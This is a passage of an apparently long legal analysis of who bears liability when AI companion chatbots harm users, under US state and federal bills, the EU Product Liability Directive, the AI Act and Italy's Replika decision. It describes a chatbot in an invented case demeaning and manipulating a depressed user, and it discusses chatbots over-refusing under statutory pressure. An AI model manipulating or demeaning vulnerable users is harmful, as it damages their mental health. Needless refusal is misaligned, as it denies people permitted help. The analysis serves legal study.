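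The law still allows a defendant to raise the user's conduct. A defendant may present other defenses, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity." That wording is broad enough to cover the user, a parent or the stranger who wrote a persona.

AB 316 forbids a company to argue that its model acted by itself, but allows it to argue that a reasonable company would not have expected the kind of reply the model gave. The two arguments can be hard to tell apart, because a claim that no engineer could have predicted a particular reply could mean either. Judges will probably ask whether the company is pointing to evidence about the risk or only blaming its software. The replay in the invented case would make both arguments hard to believe.

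AB 316 may change fewer outcomes than one would expect from its wording. In *Raine*, OpenAI's defenses were misuse, causation and the user's own fault, all of which the law permits. The law mainly prevents defendants from establishing a new excuse. It is also debatable whether it applies to injuries from before 2026. California statutes are not normally retroactive, but courts often apply new trial procedures to pending cases.

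### Bills in Congress and federal preemption

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would end the dispute over whether a chatbot is a service. It would also create a federal claim for defective design, missing warnings and broken express promises, and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability.

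The AI LEAD Act would have courts presume that an AI system's risks are not obvious to users under 18. Companies often argue that they need not warn about obvious dangers, so a 14-year-old who chose a "possessive partner" would have an easier warning claim than the 19-year-old who chose the same persona. The bill could also make a company that builds on someone else's model liable like a developer if it substantially changed the model or deliberately misused it. In the invented case, the supplier would argue that the persona and memory substantially changed its model.

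Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act a month later. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify chatbot users' ages with more than a self-declared birthdate. It would also create fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that encourage minors to have sexual conversations or that promote suicide. A company that let a child in after asking only for a birthdate could hardly blame the child for lying, because the law would have barred it from relying on that answer.

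Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

Federal law could also preempt the state rules, making them unenforceable where they conflict with federal law or where Congress has taken over the subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law since.

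Under the order, the draft legislation should not preempt state protections for children. This exception would help a 14-year-old more than the 19-year-old in the invented case. SB 243's protocol protects users of every age, so a preemption law that spared only child-safety rules could leave adults with less protection.

### Objections to the new rules

Companies and free-speech groups worry that statutory duties will make chatbots refuse too much. A company faces liability for missing a crisis but usually none for interrupting a novelist, so it has a reason to interrupt too many people. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill on children's use of chatbots, writing that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these tools.

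The objection is strong against bans but weaker against SB 243, because a crisis referral barely interrupts a story. Repeated notices can still lose their effect, and a company might add hundreds of them because they are cheaper than fixing the chatbot's behavior. Legislators could reduce this risk by asking for evidence that safeguards work. SB 243 moves toward this by requiring annual reports from July 2027, but one of the figures companies must report is the number of referrals, which measures activity more than safety.

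Age checks also put adults' privacy at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's systems and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had submitted documents to appeal a decision about their age. A breach at a companion app could link a person's identity to sexual role play or an account of depression.

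Supporters answer that a company can use an outside checker, keep only a yes-or-no result and delete the document. That reduces the danger if the company and the checker actually delete it. Limiting strict checks to sexual or violent role play would also help, and would make the law easier to defend under the Constitution. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that decision concerned material that states may keep from children. A law requiring the same checks for every chatbot would be harder to defend, because children have a right to receive most speech.

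The third complaint is that companies face different rules in every state. New York requires reminders for all users, California requires them only for some, and the right to sue also varies by state. A large company can apply the strictest reminder schedule everywhere, so the inconvenience is modest. Small companies have a better case, since they need legal advice for each state and may not be able to afford it.

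A single federal standard would solve that problem if it were at least as protective as the state laws it replaced. Preempting those laws without replacing them would leave injured users with whatever remained of ordinary tort law, under which they might recover nothing, depending on how fault is divided.

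## Dividing responsibility under European Union law

Unlike most American law, European Union product liability law expressly treats software as a product and does not reduce what a company that sold a defective product owes when somebody else helped cause the harm. The injured person's own fault can still reduce the award. The EU's AI Act and data protection law add duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

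### When the new rules apply

The product liability rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Each member state must write the directive into national law, with little freedom to make it stricter or more lenient. It applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed that date from 9 December.

Many member states are late in putting the new EU Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, while Austria's government had still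 not sent parliament a bill by 4 December. The German law covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay. A user in Madrid could therefore have a weaker claim in early 2027 than a user in Berlin.

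The old directive, from 1985, still applies to products already on the market. It has similar rules on the user's fault, other people's contributions and joint liability. But it does not mention software, so lawyers have long disputed whether it covers an app. It also lacks the new directive's rules on evidence and updates.

A chatbot that changes every few weeks is hard to place before or after that date. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered explanations that courts use to interpret its articles, provide that a "substantial modification" creates what is essentially a new product. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and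 also create a new hazard or increase the risk.

If the app in the invented case launched in 2025 and the user was hurt in 2027, the old law would apply unless the company had substantially modified the app after 8 December 2026. Replacing the model with a far more capable one might count as a substantial modification, but a routine fix would not. The company would therefore have a reason to call its updates minor, even if it had advertised them as major.

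### Software and information

The new directive covers software whether it runs on a phone or on the company's own computers, and whether or not the user pays. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail against a claim under the directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. But a company that builds an exempt model into a paid companion app is still liable for the model's defects.

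However, the European Union's recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reached a similar conclusion under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed this advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

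A chatbot company will compare its chatbot's replies to that column. The user can answer that the software, not a columnist, produced the reply while running, which is how the recitals describe software causing damage. This is a good argument, but no court appears to have tested it. As under *Garcia*, a complaint about the missing safeguard would be safer than one about the insult itself.

### Expected safety and foreseeable misuse

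Article 7 has a single test for every kind of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges ask what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the particular user expected, and they consider the needs of the group the product is meant for. The test resembles California's consumer expectations test but is not limited, as California's is, to failures people can judge from everyday experience.

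Unlike Texas law, Article 7 does not require a claimant to prove a reasonable alternative design. In practice, a safer alternative will often be the best evidence of a defect. In a 2009 case about airbags, Germany's highest civil court considered what safer designs had been technically possible and reasonable. A company's later improvement can also be evidence, but a court may not find a product defective solely because a better version exists.

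Three parts of the test bear on a chatbot shaped by its user:

- Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals include misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances," such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or the predictable behavior of children.
- They must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.
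- A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the company gains little by listing every possible side effect.

The user in the invented case asked a "possessive partner" to be more possessive, which is close to the intended use. If the app was built to adapt that way, the company also could not escape responsibility by showing that it had turned cruel only in this account. The company might argue that saving notes is not learning, because the underlying model never changed. That distinction seems weak, since the app behaves differently toward the user either way.

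A user who works around safeguards may be worse off in the EU than in California, where the company has to prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee. Under the directive's recitals, a court could decide that spending weeks defeating a filter was foreseeable but unreasonable, and disregard that misuse when judging what the design had to withstand.

### Psychological harm

Article 6 of the directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health." The recitals describe this as harm that a medical professional has certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. A diagnosed depressive episode that put the 19-year-old in the hospital should qualify. Humiliation and a few nights of poor sleep would not, even if the messages were vile. Invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger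 liability under the directive, though other laws may cover them.

This still helps a user who was never touched, unlike the physical-contact rule that Judge Conway applied to the emotional distress claim in *Garcia*.

### Evidence the company holds

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. The company may have to create new documents, such as a readable history of the model versions and memory notes behind one conversation. Courts can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for the user's evidence, which could include chat logs or medical records.

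The duty to disclose evidence is a bigger change for Europeans than it would be for Americans, who already have broad access to an opponent's documents. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules. If the company fails to disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that genuinely no longer has the records may avoid that presumption.

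Article 10 adds other presumptions, all of which the company can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Few similar chatbot cases exist yet, so claimants may struggle to show what is typical.

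The last presumption is the most useful to claimants in chatbot cases. It applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is "likely." The recitals mention machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI works.

A 68% probability satisfied the American but-for test in the invented case, but some European courts ordinarily demand a much higher one, so the same user could lose there without the presumption. If the user was already so ill that the probability was 34%, the presumption would probably not help, because a 34% chance is hard to call likely. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make the "excessive difficulties" condition easier to meet, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

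### Control after release

A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. Article 11 removes this defense when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, if these are within the maker's control. A maker that can send updates has control, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers is almost always in control. California's misuse instruction, by contrast, still concerns what happened after the product left the company's possession.

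The app company therefore could not argue that its chatbot was safe in the first month and that the user had made it unsafe by the fourth. If the cruelty came from the way the app stored and reused requests, the defect was in software the company controlled throughout.

A company can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defense depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company's own staff knew. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the company controls the product, so a company that kept running its chatbot in 2027 could hardly rely on what researchers did not know in 2024. Member states may restrict the defense, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

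### The user's fault and everyone else's

Under Article 13, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured user's own fault contributed to the damage. If a third person contributed, the company still owes the user the full amount, but it can then try to recover part of that from the third person under national law.

This would change both sides' positions in several American disputes. Suzanne Adams's son would count as a third person, so if a court found that a defective chatbot had helped cause her death, his crime would not reduce what the company owed. Parents who supervised a child badly would probably be third persons too, though the company might be able to claim a contribution from them. A stranger who wrote the cruel persona would also be a third person. Because the company invited the public to write personas, it would also struggle to argue that the stranger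 had modified the app outside its control.

Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the supplier of a defective model may have to pay an insolvent app company's share. The supplier has a defense if the defect lay in the design of the finished app. In the invented case, the supplier would attribute the injury to the persona and memory. The user would reply that the model was already defective, because without either it demeaned a depressed person in 15% of runs.

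The table is for a case in which the loss is €1,000,000, the court holds both companies liable and the user bears 25% of the fault in every row except the last. The American figures, in dollars, are the ones already calculated.

| Situation | Florida | California | Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $750,000 | $750,000 | €750,000 |
| The app company is insolvent | $150,000 | $390,000 in negligence, up to $750,000 in strict liability | €750,000, all from the supplier |
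| A stranger bears 20%, and both companies can pay | $550,000 | $630,000 in negligence | €750,000 |
| The user bears 55% | $0 | $450,000 | Set by the national court, possibly €0 |

The last row shows a weakness in the directive for users. It has no fixed cutoff like the one in Florida and Texas, but it does not guarantee that a user who was mostly at fault will recover anything. Judges in different countries could treat the same four months of requests very differently.

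The user's compensable loss is also likely to be smaller. The directive requires compensation for pain and distress only as far as national law allows, and European courts usually award much less for pain than American juries do. If a court valued the user's distress at €50,000 instead of €600,000, the total loss would be €450,000 and the user would collect €337,500. That is less than half of what the user would collect in Florida or California if both companies could pay. If the app company were insolvent, the user would still collect €337,500, which is more than the $150,000 available in Florida.

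Article 15 bars any contract term that limits the company's liability to the injured person under the directive, so a waiver in the terms of use has no effect on this claim. If the user ignored a clear warning, the company could still cite that as evidence of the user's fault.

Each member state's own law still governs claims based on a company's carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies that build an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the rules.

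### Foreseeable misuse and manipulation under the AI Act

Public authorities enforce the AI Act, which gives injured people no claim for damages. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. Companies that make high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must assess and manage the risks of such misuse.

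Most companion apps are not high-risk, so this duty does not apply to them directly. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). It did not postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

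The bans in Article 5 apply to any AI system, high-risk or not. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers exploiting a person's vulnerability because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require that the system have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that every condition must be met.

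The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) discuss companion apps whose human-like emotional cues can create attachment and addiction-like use, sometimes with serious psychological harm. Under the guidelines, companies should also build in feasible safeguards against foreseeable misuse that would breach Article 5. A company therefore cannot assume that a user's request takes the result outside the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as Freshfields notes, and the Court of Justice has the final word.

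Ordinary persuasion remains legal. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the guidelines, a system may appeal to reason and emotion if it is open about its objectives and how it works. The firm lists a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative's voice to carry out a scam as an example of a prohibited system.

A ban would be hard to apply to the first three months of the invented case, because the user chose a possessive character, knew it was fiction and apparently got what they wanted. After the report of depression, the chatbot's statement that nobody else wanted the user looks more like manipulation, because it could discourage them from seeking other company. The company would say that it never purposefully used such a technique. Under the vulnerability ban, which does not list loneliness, a regulator would not have to prove a manipulative technique but would have to show that the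 depression amounted to a disability. That is easier to show for a long illness than for a recent low mood.

A breach of Article 5 of the AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also describes enforcement as highly fragmented. A breach might help the user's lawsuit too, if a court treated Article 5 as a mandatory safety requirement and presumed the chatbot defective.

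### Italy's decision against Replika

Data protection law has already produced a penalty against a companion app. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. Garante privacy's *AI*, the press release announcing the fine, gives three main findings about the app as it stood on 2 February 2023:

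- Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data.
- Its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects.
- It had no way of checking ages, either at registration or during use, although it said that minors were excluded.

The authority also found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient. It ordered the company to comply with the law and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. According to the press release, an appeal against the decision is pending.

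Garante privacy's decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records what Luka did to have the block lifted. The company added a birthdate check and made anyone it refused wait 24 hours before entering a different date. If a user said during a chat that they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm their age through the same kind of check, so a child who had already entered a false birthdate could presumably do so again.

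Luka also argued that users gave explicit consent by volunteering sensitive information in their chats. The fine does not appear to settle that argument. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board of European data protection authorities, lists the articles on lawful processing, transparency and data protection by design, but not Article 9, which governs sensitive data.

None of the three findings depended on what users had typed. The Garante did not have to decide whether Replika had harassed users, as many reviewers said it had, or whether those users had provoked it. A company needs a legal basis before it stores any messages, and it has to explain its data use to all users, however they behave.

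The decision therefore does little to settle who is responsible for a particular cruel reply, and the fine does not compensate users. A user who suffered from unlawful use of their data can sue separately under the EU's data protection regulation, which covers distress without requiring a medical diagnosis. They would have to prove that the unlawful use caused the distress. In the invented case, this would be easier to prove if the app had used a stored note about the user's depression to write the insult than if it had merely lacked a proper privacy policy.
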